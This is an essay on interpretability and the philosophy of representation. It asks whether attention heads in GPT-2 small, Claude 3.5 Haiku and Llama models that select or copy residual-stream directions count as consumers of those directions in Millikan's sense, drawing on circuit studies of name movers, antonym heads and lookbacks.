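Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "backup" is a misleading name because nothing switches on. They varied the outputs of two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, by degrees. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the outputs were normal, at −1 they were those from the same sentence with the names exchanged, and at 0 they were halfway between. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later head contributed to the right name's lead. A straight line fitted the results well for seven of the ten heads they tested:

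$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was negative for all seven heads, so each contributed more as the name movers' signal weakened. If a head responded only when that signal was very weak, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these heads always oppose the name movers, and that removing the name movers just stops this opposition.

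This fits L10H7 very well, since its slope was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. It fits the backup heads less well. Of the four that Wang and colleagues had described as most like name movers, L10H1 and L10H6 had slopes indistinguishable from zero, L10H10's was only −0.02, and L9H0 was in too early a layer to be tested. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their doses were a better test of whether the response was smooth than of whether it was exactly linear, and that ten heads on one task can't show how general the pattern is. They don't rule out that some heads really switch on.

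They also compared the slopes with the weights. Heads whose query weights were better suited to reading the name movers' output had steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlations for keys and values were not significant. The layout of the task makes this difference likely, because the name movers write at the final "to". A later head acting there can read their output through its query, but its keys and values at the earlier names come from positions that this output can't reach.

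### How complete the account is

The 26 heads achieve 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head is held at its average output. But Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 logits, nearly as large as the original difference of 3.56. The model therefore contains other ways of doing the task outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLPs contribute, although removing every MLP after the first leaves the model unable to do the task.

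They used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives her something. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

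GPT-2 small is also less reliable at the task than its 99.3% success rate suggests, because that figure only measures how often the model prefers the right name to the other one. Mueller and colleagues report 92% accuracy when the model has to produce the right name outright. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its own set of prompts. The circuit explains why the model prefers one name to the other, which is only part of producing the right word.

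The circuit is now so well known that an AI agent asked to rediscover it may report the right heads from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reproduces an answer from GPT-5 (2026) that describes the circuit and gives the correct numbers of two name movers, but wrongly names L7H6 as an S-inhibition head and credits the work to Anthropic.

In Pythia-160m, a model of similar size, Merullo and colleagues found an inhibition head that also acts on a name mover mainly through one component. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them don't attend to either name.

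The task itself does not require this division of labour either. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task, with six possible names. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%. A one-layer model with two heads was always right.

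In a one-layer model, no head can read another's output, and the query at the last position is the same for every sequence, so nothing can steer a name mover's attention away from the repeated name. Instead, the two heads' outputs add up to favor the right name. One head raises the logits of both names, and the other mainly raises the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's. When Adhikari gave the model two layers with one head each, the second head used the first one's output mainly through its queries and keys, as the name movers do in GPT-2 small.

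## Is a head that uses a direction only to select a consumer of it?

The position signal in GPT-2 small changes which name the name movers attend to, but it never appears in the answer. To decide whether the name movers consume it, we need to separate three claims:

- *Causal use*: the direction changes what the head does.
- *Consumption*: the head is a consumer in Millikan's sense, so it has a job that depends on the direction being accurate.
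- *Determinate content*: the way the head uses the direction settles what the direction represents.

Each claim requires more than the one above it. It is easy to show causal use by patching and then assume the rest.

### The case for consumption

A head that uses a direction only to decide where to attend can be a consumer of it in Millikan's sense, because her account doesn't require a consumer to pass the sign on. The head qualifies if it behaves differently depending on the direction, if this behaviour normally succeeds only when the direction is accurate, and if training preserved the response because of those successes.

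Patching the position signal moves the name movers' attention between "Mary" and "John" and also changes what they write. Across 500 samples, Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between how much a name mover attended to a name and how far its output pointed towards that name.

The name movers' success also depends on the signal. When Wang and colleagues inverted both the position signal and the token signal, the name movers copied "John". The inverted signals came from sentences in which Mary does the giving, where "John" is the right answer. The heads did what would have succeeded if the signals had been accurate, rather than simply getting worse at the task, which is what we would expect of a consumer with false information.

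Similar errors occur without patching. When an extra sentence repeats the right name as well, GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one nearly a quarter of the time. In these passages, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They probably mark both names as ones to avoid, though Wang and colleagues did not work out the mechanism.

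The claim about training is the hardest to support, because Wang and colleagues studied a finished model. Sentences about two people and a gift must be rare in ordinary text, so training probably rewarded something broader. Merullo and colleagues found that, on web text, the S-inhibition heads are mainly active in lists and other places where repetition would be a mistake. For example, they attend from a comma back to items already in the list. Avoiding repetition in lists would reduce prediction errors often enough for training to preserve it, but this evidence is indirect. We have better evidence for the gate direction, which formed in Gao and Gao's small transformers only when it could reduce errors.

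There is therefore a good case that the position signal has a consumer by Millikan's standard. The same is true of the spark in a flintlock pistol, which is why the separate-mechanisms condition matters.

### Applying the separate mechanisms condition

The condition holds if what registers a sign and what produces the response are separate, and neither is part of the other. The philosopher who proposed it discussed ants, trees and brains, so applying it to an attention head extends the proposal, and parts of that application are debatable.

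The obvious way to apply it is to say that the query-key circuit registers the position signal and the output-value circuit produces the response. We then have two things to explain, as with the ants. We can explain how a name mover writes "Mary" without mentioning the position signal, as Wang and colleagues do with their copying test, which uses only the output-value matrix. But we need the signal to explain why the head writes "Mary" rather than "John" in this sentence.

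The main objection is that the query-key circuit helps to produce the response, because it computes the weights by which the head multiplies every value before writing anything. The circuit would then be part of the generating mechanism, just as the potassium channels are part of the joint that moves a silk tree's leaf.

The force of this objection depends on which behaviour we have in mind:

| Behaviour | What generates it | Is the query-key circuit separate from this? |
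|---|---|---|
| Writing a weighted mixture of values | The whole head | No |
| Writing a particular name forward | The output-value circuit, when the head attends to that name | Arguably |
| Predicting the next token | The matrix that produces the logits | Yes |

The condition is too easy to meet if we take the behaviour to be predicting the next token. The matrix that produces the logits is separate from every earlier component, so any direction that an earlier component reads would pass. If we instead take the behaviour to be writing a weighted mixture, the condition fails, but only because that description includes selecting.

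Copying a particular name forward fits the definition of a consumer best. A generative mechanism only has to produce an output that constitutes the behaviour in the right context. Attention to the name could provide that context, much as a trigger does for an ant's motor system.

One weakness of this comparison is that an ant's motor system can respond to many things unrelated to its alarm detector, while a head's output-value circuit always depends on its query-key circuit. If the silk tree fails the condition because its leaf can never move without the potassium channels, the head seems to fail for the same reason.

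A better reply uses the definition of the minimal sensitive mechanism, which is the *narrowest* mechanism whose function involves responding to the sign. The whole query-key circuit is too broad, because a name mover attends to names in general and the position signal only shifts its attention from one name to another. $W_{QK}$ is a sum of simple pieces, so we can count only the pieces that respond to the position signal as the mechanism. Without those pieces, the head should still attend to names and copy them, but it would choose badly between them. This differs from the silk tree, which could not move its leaf at all without potassium channels.

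On this version, the pieces that read the position signal are not part of what generates the response, though both rely on softmax, because the condition allows two separate mechanisms to share a component. This version requires us to treat part of a matrix as a mechanism with its own function, and the evidence on whether models divide up this way is mixed. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that where attention goes and what it moves are probably coupled. But they also found groups of induction features with nearly identical attention patterns, which must therefore differ in what they move. We would expect this if one way of selecting where to attend served many different contents.

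The position signal probably meets the condition, although someone who prefers to treat the head as a single mechanism could reasonably disagree. But the condition is meant to be sufficient for representation, not necessary, so they would still have to answer the argument from Millikan's account.

### Is the direction just an arbitrary tag?

A head that only selects might seem to respond to a match between two tags, whatever the tags represent. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* gives an example in a toy task, where one set of random matrices encodes the hidden variables in the addresses and another set encodes them in the pointer. The head learned to match the two codes, and any other random matrices would presumably have worked as well.

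The tags are arbitrary, but this is not a problem in itself, since most signs are. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, study arbitrary signals with a game devised by the philosopher David Lewis. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act, and both benefit if the act suits the state. With two states, two signals and two acts, two arrangements work perfectly. They differ only in which signal goes with which state, and the signals have content in both.

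The point about matching is more serious. If we swapped the codes for "cat" and "dog" everywhere an induction head reads them, in both its queries and its keys, the head would attend to exactly the same positions as before. The codes must match when the words match, but it doesn't matter which code goes with which word.

This is a problem for the claim that the direction has determinate content, but the head still counts as a consumer of it, because the head fetches the wrong word if an earlier component writes a tag at the wrong position. For a head like this, perhaps we can say only that a matching query and key together represent two words as the same.

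For other heads, what a tag is about matters much more. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied heads that pick out the items in a list that meet some condition, in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. These heads' queries encode the condition compactly. The researchers could extract this encoding and use it to filter a different list, in another format or language, or even as part of another task. This would not work if the tag had no meaning outside its original prompt.

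Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose attention from a country's name to a city depends on whether the city is in that country. They wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in the same country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, that average is −0.47, and the average between countries and foreign cities is close to zero.

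Swapping the codes for France and Japan in this head's queries would leave its behaviour unchanged only if we also swapped French cities with Japanese ones in its keys. The more facts of this kind a head's matching depends on, the fewer ways there are to relabel its codes without changing its behaviour.

### Does the head respond only to a pair?

A head can count as a consumer of a direction in its query, and not only of the query-key pair, even though the direction has no effect unless some key matches it. Many signs work only in combination with something else. A honeybee's response to a scent depends on its memory of where the flowers are, and we still count the scent as what prompts the flight. Needing a matching key also helps a head respond flexibly, because the same query direction can lead it to different positions in different texts.

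The name sentences are an especially clear case because the keys at the first two names can't depend on which name the sentence will repeat. Any difference the repetition makes must therefore come from the query.

In other cases, the pair is a better candidate for what the head consumes. For example, Gao and Gao's class direction had almost no effect unless they wrote it at both the labels and the final arrow.

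Besides storing a condition in the query, the models that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied sometimes checked each item against the condition as they processed it and stored the result as a flag with the item. A later head could then select flagged items without encoding the original condition in its query, so the interesting content would be on the key side.

This objection means that what a direction represents to a head may involve what the head matches it with. It doesn't rule out consumption or count against causal use, which we can test for each direction by holding the other fixed.

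### Does competition between positions matter?

Because of softmax, a direction's effect on a position's attention weight depends on the scores of all the other positions the head can attend to. In the earlier example, adding 2 to one of two equal scores raised that position's weight from 0.50 to 0.88. If "Mary" and "John" both score 0 and a third position scores 6, adding 2 to the score of "Mary" raises its weight only from about 0.002 to 0.018.

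A direction can therefore have a large causal effect in one text and almost none in another, but the head can still have the function of responding to it. On Millikan's view, a mechanism can have a function that it rarely performs. Sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs, for example, though most never do. Competition is also common in systems that choose between actions. If a person does whatever seems most valuable, each option's estimated value matters only in comparison with the others, but the person still uses all the estimates.

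In practice, we may fail to notice how a head uses a direction. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" just by giving A's keys higher scores. If A's score were 3 higher than B's and there were no other positions, B would get 5% of the attention when A is present and all of it when A is absent. Luger and colleagues have studied only one query and one key at a time, which would not reveal a rule like this, and they don't know how often heads use one.

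### Must the content survive in the output?

A name mover's output doesn't carry the position signal, but the head may still have used that signal to decide where to attend.

A consumer's response to a signal doesn't have to preserve the signal's content, as vervet alarm calls show. A monkey that hears the leopard call climbs a tree. It might climb the same way to reach fruit, so nothing in the movement encodes a leopard. The call is still useful, because climbing is the right thing to do when a leopard is near. If the response had to preserve the content, the monkey that climbs would not be a consumer, and a monkey that only repeated the call would have a better claim to be one.

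Papineau's view that interpreting a sign means acting on it supports the same conclusion. A head that selects acts by fetching from one position rather than another. This act suits the content of the position signal, just as climbing suits the content of the leopard call, because when the first name is the repeated one, the other name is usually the right one to fetch.

Because this information is lost, a probe on a name mover's output may find no trace of the position signal. To find consumers of this kind, we have to change the signal and check whether the head attends where we would expect from the signal's supposed content.

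### "Opposite" in a French prompt

Kamath and colleagues studied a case in which the direction used to select where to attend seems to have a richer meaning than a position in a list. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (French for "The opposite of 'small' is"), and the model completed it with *grand* ("big").

An earlier attribution graph had shown features for "small" leading to features for "large". The researchers suspected that certain heads turn a word's meaning into its opposite, but with attention frozen they couldn't explain how those heads became active on this prompt. Kamath and colleagues traced the connections from "small" to "large" and found that a limited set of heads carried them. The attention scores of these heads depended partly on "opposite" features on the query side and partly on "adjective" features on the key side.

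Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made "large" much less likely. The model began to predict *petit* itself, along with words of similar meaning such as *peu* ("little") and *faible* ("weak"). Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

After the intervention, the model still continued in French and stayed on the subject of smallness, whereas general damage might have produced unrelated words. It had apparently lost only the step from a word to its opposite. The heads that make this step probably attended less to *petit*, while other heads kept promoting words related to "small".

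Because the researchers changed only the query side, this establishes causal use through selection.

The case that the heads consume the "opposite" features is also fairly strong. If those features had been active on a prompt that asked for a synonym, the heads would presumably have led the model to the wrong answer. One could test this by adding the features to such a prompt and seeing whether the model answers *grand*. Training would have tended to preserve the heads' response to these features, because text that announces an opposite usually then gives one.

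*Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* gives independent evidence that some heads can produce opposites without a direction for "opposite" in the query. It looked for such heads in 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters, using 54 pairs of words such as "hot" and "cold". Its test was like the copying test for name movers, but checked whether a word's opposite scored highest among the 108 words.

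The best head in Pythia-1b gave the listed opposite for just over 60% of the words, and some of its errors were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud". Heads of this kind appeared in 11 of the 13 models, judging by visual inspection. One head in Pythia-2.8b seemed to lower the logit of the original word and raise that of its opposite.

A further experiment tested whether models use these heads when they run. The prompt was a list of pairs such as "true false" and "hot cold", with no explicit request for an opposite. In two of the four models tested, removing the head that had scored highest on the weights did more damage than removing any other head. The pattern of the list can therefore apparently lead a model to use these heads.

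If the heads in Haiku are similar, the "opposite" case fits the separate mechanisms condition well. The output-value circuit explains how a head turns "small" into "large", and the "opposite" feature explains why it does so here. But Haiku is a different model, far more capable than any of the 13, and its heads might divide these functions differently.

The experiment is weakest as evidence of determinate content. "Opposite" is the researchers' label for a group of features. Those features might represent that the text requires an opposite, or more broadly that a contrasting word comes next. They might also work as an instruction to reverse the adjective's meaning. Suppressing them should make *grand* less likely on any of these readings.

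### How far selection fixes content

Shea and colleagues offer a way to calculate what a signal represents from the way a receiver uses it. They distinguish two kinds of content:

- *Informational content* is how probable each state of the world is, given the signal.
- *Functional content* is how much each state contributes to keeping the signal in use.

To calculate functional content, they measure how far the payoff in each state where the signal occurs exceeds the best average payoff available without signals. They weight each gain by the probability of that state given the signal, then scale the results to add up to one. If the gains differ between sender and receiver, they use the smaller. Within a model, we can treat the payoff as shared, since training reduces a single measure of error for all its parts.

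Suppose that each of the two names is equally likely to be the repeated one, which simplifies the position signal, and that fetching the right name scores 1 and the wrong name 0. Without a signal, the best average score is 0.5. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, a negative number made the name mover avoid the first name, so suppose that with a negative number it always fetches the second. It then scores 1 if the first name is the repeated one, a gain of 0.5, and 0 otherwise, which is no gain. The functional content of the negative number is therefore entirely "the first name is the repeated one".

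Suppose the S-inhibition heads get the signal wrong 30% of the time. The informational content becomes 70% "the first name" and 30% "the second name". The functional content doesn't change, because fetching the second name still produces a gain only when the first name is the repeated one. The signal can therefore be false, which should be possible for a representation.

Selection seems to give the direction a precise content here, but much of the precision comes from how we described the states. In these sentences, the repeated name is also the giver's name and the wrong name to predict, and the calculation works equally well with any of these descriptions. Sentences that repeat both names help a little to distinguish them, because the model's errors suggest that the signal tracks repetition more than who is giving. But the name mover's success depends most directly on which name comes next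 in the text.

If we consider only the consumer, the content therefore seems to be something like "the first name doesn't come next", but "the first name has appeared twice" looks better once we also consider the producer, as Millikan does. Both descriptions seem too narrow, because the same heads are also used in lists. Shea and colleagues allow a signal to have a disjunctive content, such as "snake or wild dog" for an alarm call that helps against both, and the position signal may need something similar.

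A selecting direction might also work more like an instruction than a statement. "Skip the first name" is at least as good a description of the position signal as "the first name has appeared twice". The calculation above can't distinguish these readings, because it assigns every signal a state of the world. The difference matters for belief, since an instruction can't be true or false.

Some heads respond in the same way to several apparently different directions. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Haiku that helps answer multiple-choice questions by attending to positions with a "correct answer" feature. On ordinary text, the same head helps classify a passage's sentiment and track who is speaking in a dialogue. In each case it copies forward content that the model has marked as relevant, but the features that mark it differ.

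These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so "correct answer" affects the head's attention in much the same way as other features for relevant content. The feature may well represent correctness because of how earlier layers produce it or how other heads use it, but this head's use of it supports only a broader interpretation, such as "this is the content to repeat".

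A different head in Haiku makes finer distinctions. The tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and this head, among other things, attends from the second token to the first. The features that its query-key circuit treats as most similar to a feature for years are all about years, so the content looks much more definite. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor the pairs of features behind its scores had shown that limit.

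## Is a head that copies a direction a consumer of it?

There is a good argument that a head that only copies a direction is a relay, which passes the sign on to some later component that is the consumer. Copying still looks like a more obvious way to use a direction than using it to decide where to attend, because the head outputs the direction or some transform of it.

With the attention weights fixed, a head applies the same linear map to a direction regardless of what else is in the residual stream at that position. A typical copying head also treats different contents alike. For example, a name mover copies "Mary" the same way it copies "John", with no response specific to either name.

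A head that copies a direction is like a telegraph clerk who receives the message "the mine has flooded" and taps it out to the next office without reading it. The clerk's movements depend on each letter of the message, but a broker at the far end acts on it by selling shares in the mine. If the message is false, the broker loses money even though the clerk relayed it correctly.

A copying head clearly passes only the first of the four tests for a consumer, which is that patching its values changes what happens later. It seems to succeed whenever its output matches its input, even if the input is false. With the attention weights fixed, it can respond to the direction in only one way. The same circuit registers the direction and produces the response, so copying seems to fail the condition that these have separate mechanisms.

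Could we say that $W_V$ registers the direction and $W_O$ produces the response? The trouble is that only their product matters. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$,

$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V^T = (W_O M)(M^{-1} W_V^T)$$

so we could move part of the work from one matrix to the other without changing anything the head copies. There is no fact about where registering stops and producing starts. Still, the condition is only a sufficient one, so failing it doesn't settle the question.

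The relay argument also needs more than the fact that the head applies the same map every time, since every component of a trained model applies a fixed function to its input. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) draws a more useful distinction between content-specific and non-content-specific steps. A content-specific step works only because of the particular contents at its input and output. For example, an image classifier maps some images to "train" and others to "cherry", and we can learn almost nothing from the first mapping about what the second should be. A non-content-specific step applies the same procedure to any content, and the procedure is right for the same reason each time.

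Ordinary copying is non-content-specific, but so is much of logic. One of Shea's examples is the inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies". The same inference would work for any animal, yet someone who draws the conclusion is certainly using the premises. So treating all contents alike is not enough to make something a relay. The person making the inference also reaches a conclusion that neither premise states, while the clerk ends up with the message that came in.

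### Delivery as a job

One reply is that copying heads also have a function, which is to deliver information, and that they can fail at it. A later component can use a name only if the name is in the residual stream at its own position or at one it can attend to. A head that scrambled the names it moved would be useless, and training would not have preserved it.

But failing to deliver a message intact is different from a failure caused by a false message. The same distinction applies to DNA. Cells copy their DNA when they divide, and copying errors can be serious, but the copying machinery would reproduce a useless sequence as faithfully as a useful one. In *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, Godfrey-Smith (2013) instead identifies the machinery that builds proteins from genes as their reader. He thinks this reader is the best justification for taking talk of genetic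 coding seriously.

Copying heads do need accurate input to help the model predict well. If the stream at "Mary" wrongly carried the direction for "Martha", a name mover would promote "Martha", and the model's prediction would be worse. The telegraph depends on accuracy in the same way. Nobody would pay for a service that carried only false messages, so the clerk's job exists because enough of the messages are true. This explains why the whole chain from sender to broker is worth having, but it doesn't make each link in the chain a consumer of the message.

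On this reply, the head has a role in a longer system that consumes the direction. We can therefore say what goes wrong when the head garbles a name, but the later component is still the consumer.

### Memory as a message over time

Thinking about memory makes the later component easier to identify. Godfrey-Smith describes memory as sending messages over time, with a present self leaving marks that a future self can consult. Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that the stages of a person's life are more like separate agents than the parts of a brain are, because each stage has its own complete set of beliefs and desires.

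A transformer fits this description fairly well. It applies the same weights at every position, so the "future self" at the end of a sentence is the whole network again, reading vectors it computed earlier. Those vectors stay available, and a head can select one by its key.

It is less clear that brains work like this. Godfrey-Smith describes a dispute in which Randy Gallistel and Adam King argue that brains must have a memory they can write to and read from by address, as computers do. On the more orthodox view, experience leaves traces that usefully affect later behaviour without anything reading them. Godfrey-Smith suggests calling this "write-activate" memory. Attention looks closer to the memory Gallistel and King describe.

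In the signalling game from the previous section, a receiver turns signs into acts. If attention is a way of consulting memory, copying a direction is like taking a note out of a drawer. That is a step towards acting on the note, but someone could also put it back unread. Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that not everything downstream of a sign is a receiver, and that a row of causes is not automatically a system of sender and receiver. The best candidate for the reader is whatever responds to the copied direction at the later position, with the copying head as the part of that system that fetches it.

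They also note that early accounts of how neurons evolved often treated conduction, or carrying activity from one part of the body to another, as the neuron's essential role. It later became clear that neurons also create new patterns of activity. Some heads do more than conduct, but the relay argument applies in full to any head that only conducts.

### Heads that change what they carry

The output-value circuit rarely makes an exact copy, but not every change counts as acting on the content. When the previous-token head behind induction copies "cat" to the position of "sat", it has to label "cat" as the previous token, because a plain copy would wrongly mark "sat" as "cat". But a clerk could add a similar label to every telegram, stamping it with the name of the office it came from, without reading any of them.

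Reversing the sign of a direction as it is copied doesn't make a head a consumer of it either. L10H7, the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, lowers the logit of nearly any token it attends to, so it treats different tokens alike, just as a name mover does. If it is more of a consumer than a simple relay is, that is because it changes the prediction directly, which a head that raised the same logit would also do.

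Antonym heads, by contrast, need an output-value circuit that pairs particular words with particular other words, such as "hot" with "cold" and "small" with "large". This is much closer to what Shea calls a content-specific step, because the correct output depends on what the word means.

The relay argument therefore fails for antonym heads, because what they write depends on what the word means. They resemble Papineau's example of a consumer in vision, the stage that assembles edges into objects. An antonym head still falls short on flexibility, because it gives one fixed answer to each word it attends to. Its output-value circuit also both registers the word and produces the response. But I would count it as a simple consumer in Millikan's sense.

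### Copying straight into the prediction

When a name mover writes at the final position, its output largely goes straight to the matrix that produces the logits, so there may be no other component that reads what the head copied. In that case, copying the direction is almost the same as using it.

If interpreting a sign means acting on it, as Papineau holds, then the name mover and the output matrix together interpret the direction for "Mary" by raising the probability of "Mary". Their success also depends on the direction accurately identifying the word at the position the head attended to. But this use doesn't require the direction to represent a person called Mary, or anything about her.

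The consumer here is a very short system made up of the name mover and the output matrix, not the name mover alone. The head's output raises the right logit only because the output matrix reads the copied direction in a particular way. If we scrambled the matrix, the same copy would promote some other word. Some of the name's effect also takes a longer route, through L10H7's queries.

### Where the chain ends

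If a copying head never counts as the consumer of a direction, we have to look for the consumer in a later reader, and keep looking if that reader is another copying head. The search must end, because a model has a limited number of layers before it outputs a token. But if the output were always the consumer, everything the model represents would have the same consumer, and the idea of a consumer would tell us little about how the model works.

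A chain of copies can end earlier, when a component uses the copied information to make a choice. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced an example in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used short stories about two characters, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model had to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character had no way of knowing. It answered correctly about 95% of the time when neither character could see the other.

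The mechanism they propose, which they call a lookback, has four parts:

- The *source reference* is a tag that identifies something earlier in the text. In these stories it is an ordering tag, which marks a character, object or drink as the first or second of its kind, whatever the word is.
- The *address* is a copy of the tag at the position the model may need to return to.
- The *payload* is other information at that same position, which the model may want to retrieve.
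- The *pointer* is a second copy of the tag, at the later position where the model needs the payload.

A head at the later position forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. It attends to the position with the matching address, and its output-value circuit copies the payload from there to the later position. As with Gao and Gao's query code, the query and key need not be identical to match. Both are copies of the same earlier tag in a lookback, whereas in an induction head only the key is a copy, because the query comes from the second occurrence of the word itself.

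Answering the question takes two lookbacks in a row:

| | First lookback | Second lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer, at the end of the prompt | Tags of the character and object in the question | Tag of the right drink |
| Address, at each drink word | Tags of the character and object that go with it | Tag of that drink |
| Payload, at each drink word | Tag of that drink | The drink word itself |

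The first lookback retrieves the drink's tag, "second drink", as its payload, and the second lookback uses that tag as its pointer to retrieve "coffee".

### An answer that neither run gave

To test this, Prakash and colleagues paired each story with another in which the characters and objects came in the opposite order and the drinks were new. Suppose the right answer is "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the other. They ran the model on the original, but replaced the stream vector at the final colon, just before the answer, with the one from the other story. They repeated this at every layer, for 80 pairs of stories.

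If the patched vector already contains the word, the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the tag for "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the current story and answer "beer". Neither run would give "beer" without the patch, although the word appears in the original story.

Patching anywhere from layer 34 to layer 52 consistently produced "beer", while patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. So in the earlier range, the final position holds a tag that identifies which drink to retrieve, and the model replaces this tag with the word between layers 52 and 56.

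The regress therefore ends in two places, one for the tag and one for the drink word. The heads that bring the tag to the final position look like relays when we consider them alone. The heads that later use the tag in their queries are good candidates for consumers of it because, as with the name movers, they copy the wrong word if the tag is wrong. Those same heads also copy the drink word, whose chain ends in the prediction, so one head can consume one direction and carry another.

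Prakash and colleagues also swapped the tags at the characters and objects, and the results supported the earlier point that relabelling both sides of a match leaves a head's attention unchanged. When they let the later computation adjust to the swap, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the pointer and address changed together. When they held the vectors at the drink words fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34.

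The evidence has a gap because these patches replaced vectors in the residual stream, or subspaces of them, without changing queries and values separately. The claim that the tag works through queries rests partly on the layers where the effects start and stop. The weights also give it some support, since the query matrices of later heads line up with the subspace that holds the tag, and the value matrices of later heads line up with the one that holds the drink word. Gandikota and colleagues patched queries and values separately in their model of images and text, and found the same sequence of copying a location and then using it to select.

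Prakash and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and got similar results. They also found preliminary signs of the mechanism in BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories, but there the tag occupied a quite different subspace at the final position. The direction that works as a pointer may therefore differ between kinds of text.

When a story says that one character can see what the other does, the model appears to use a third lookback. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, only patching both together changed it. We would expect this if each patch alone left the pointer and address mismatched. These results seem to show where the model makes the match, but the payload is harder to identify. Prakash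 and colleagues suspect that it is the ordering tag of the character being watched, but *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) notes that its meaning is only partly understood.

### Copies of the answer that work as pointers

In the stories about drinks, the pointer is a position in a list, so it is easy to tell apart from the answer. In other tasks, the pointer can identify the answer itself. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve facts from lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea".

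They found three kinds of pointer. A positional pointer identifies a place in the list, as in the belief stories. A lexical pointer identifies the word in the question, so "Ann" leads to what Ann loves. A reflexive pointer identifies the answer, so a pointer for "pie" leads the model to attend to "pie" and retrieve it.

To separate the three, they patched the final position with a vector from a second list, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. In the original list, the positional pointer should then lead to "jam", the lexical pointer to "ale" and the reflexive pointer to "pie". In gemma-2-2b-it, with lists of twenty pairs or triples, the positional pointer dominated near the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the model relied more on the other two. A formula combining all three pointers predicted the models'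 output probabilities with 95% agreement.

In "Tim loves tea", the model can't copy "tea" back to "Tim", so it can't answer a later question about who loves tea by matching "tea" at "Tim". It first has to retrieve a pointer to "Tim", which a later head can then use to attend to the name. The reflexive pointer is therefore needed, even though it seems redundant because the model apparently has to know the answer to find it.

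This makes it risky to infer how a model uses a copied direction from what the direction represents. A copy of "pie" at the final position might be the answer the model is about to output, or it might be a pointer that a later head will use to find "pie". We can test this by patching the copy into a text that doesn't contain the word. The model should still output "pie" if the copy is the answer, but not if it is a pointer, because the later head would have nothing to match.

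### What a copied value leaves out

Even when a copied direction reaches the answer, it may carry less information than we would expect. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models prompts in which Anna believes a cup is blue although it is really red. They found two small subspaces. One holds a colour, and swapping its contents changes the answer to a question about the real colour 89–95% as strongly as it changes the answer to one about Anna's belief. The other, at the question, determines whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one. Swapping it changes which of the two the model gives, without bringing in a colour from the other prompt.

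The subspace that holds "blue" therefore doesn't record whether blue is what Anna believes or what is true. A head that copied only that subspace would carry the colour forward, but not whose belief it was. The distinction between belief and truth affects the answer through the second subspace, which works more like selection. Steele and colleagues suggest that this second subspace may be close to a pointer in a lookback. But they changed the residual stream, not the queries, so whether attention makes the choice is still open.

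## Directions about truth and correctness: what each kind of reading shows about belief

Researchers who want to know what a model believes often look for a truth direction, one whose strength differs between true and false statements. Some models also have directions that mark an answer as right or wrong for a particular question. A head can use these directions to decide where to attend, or copy them forward, as it can with any other direction. But whether a statement is true usually depends on how its parts relate to each other, and heads can also create a truth direction by comparing the parts.

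### Picking the correct option

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B", and a fairly small set of heads brought that letter to the final position. These heads attend to option B because of "correct answer" features on the key side. The features match partly with the query's bias, a constant term that doesn't depend on the text, so the heads always attend more to correct answers. This effect is stronger when the text seems to call for a multiple-choice answer.

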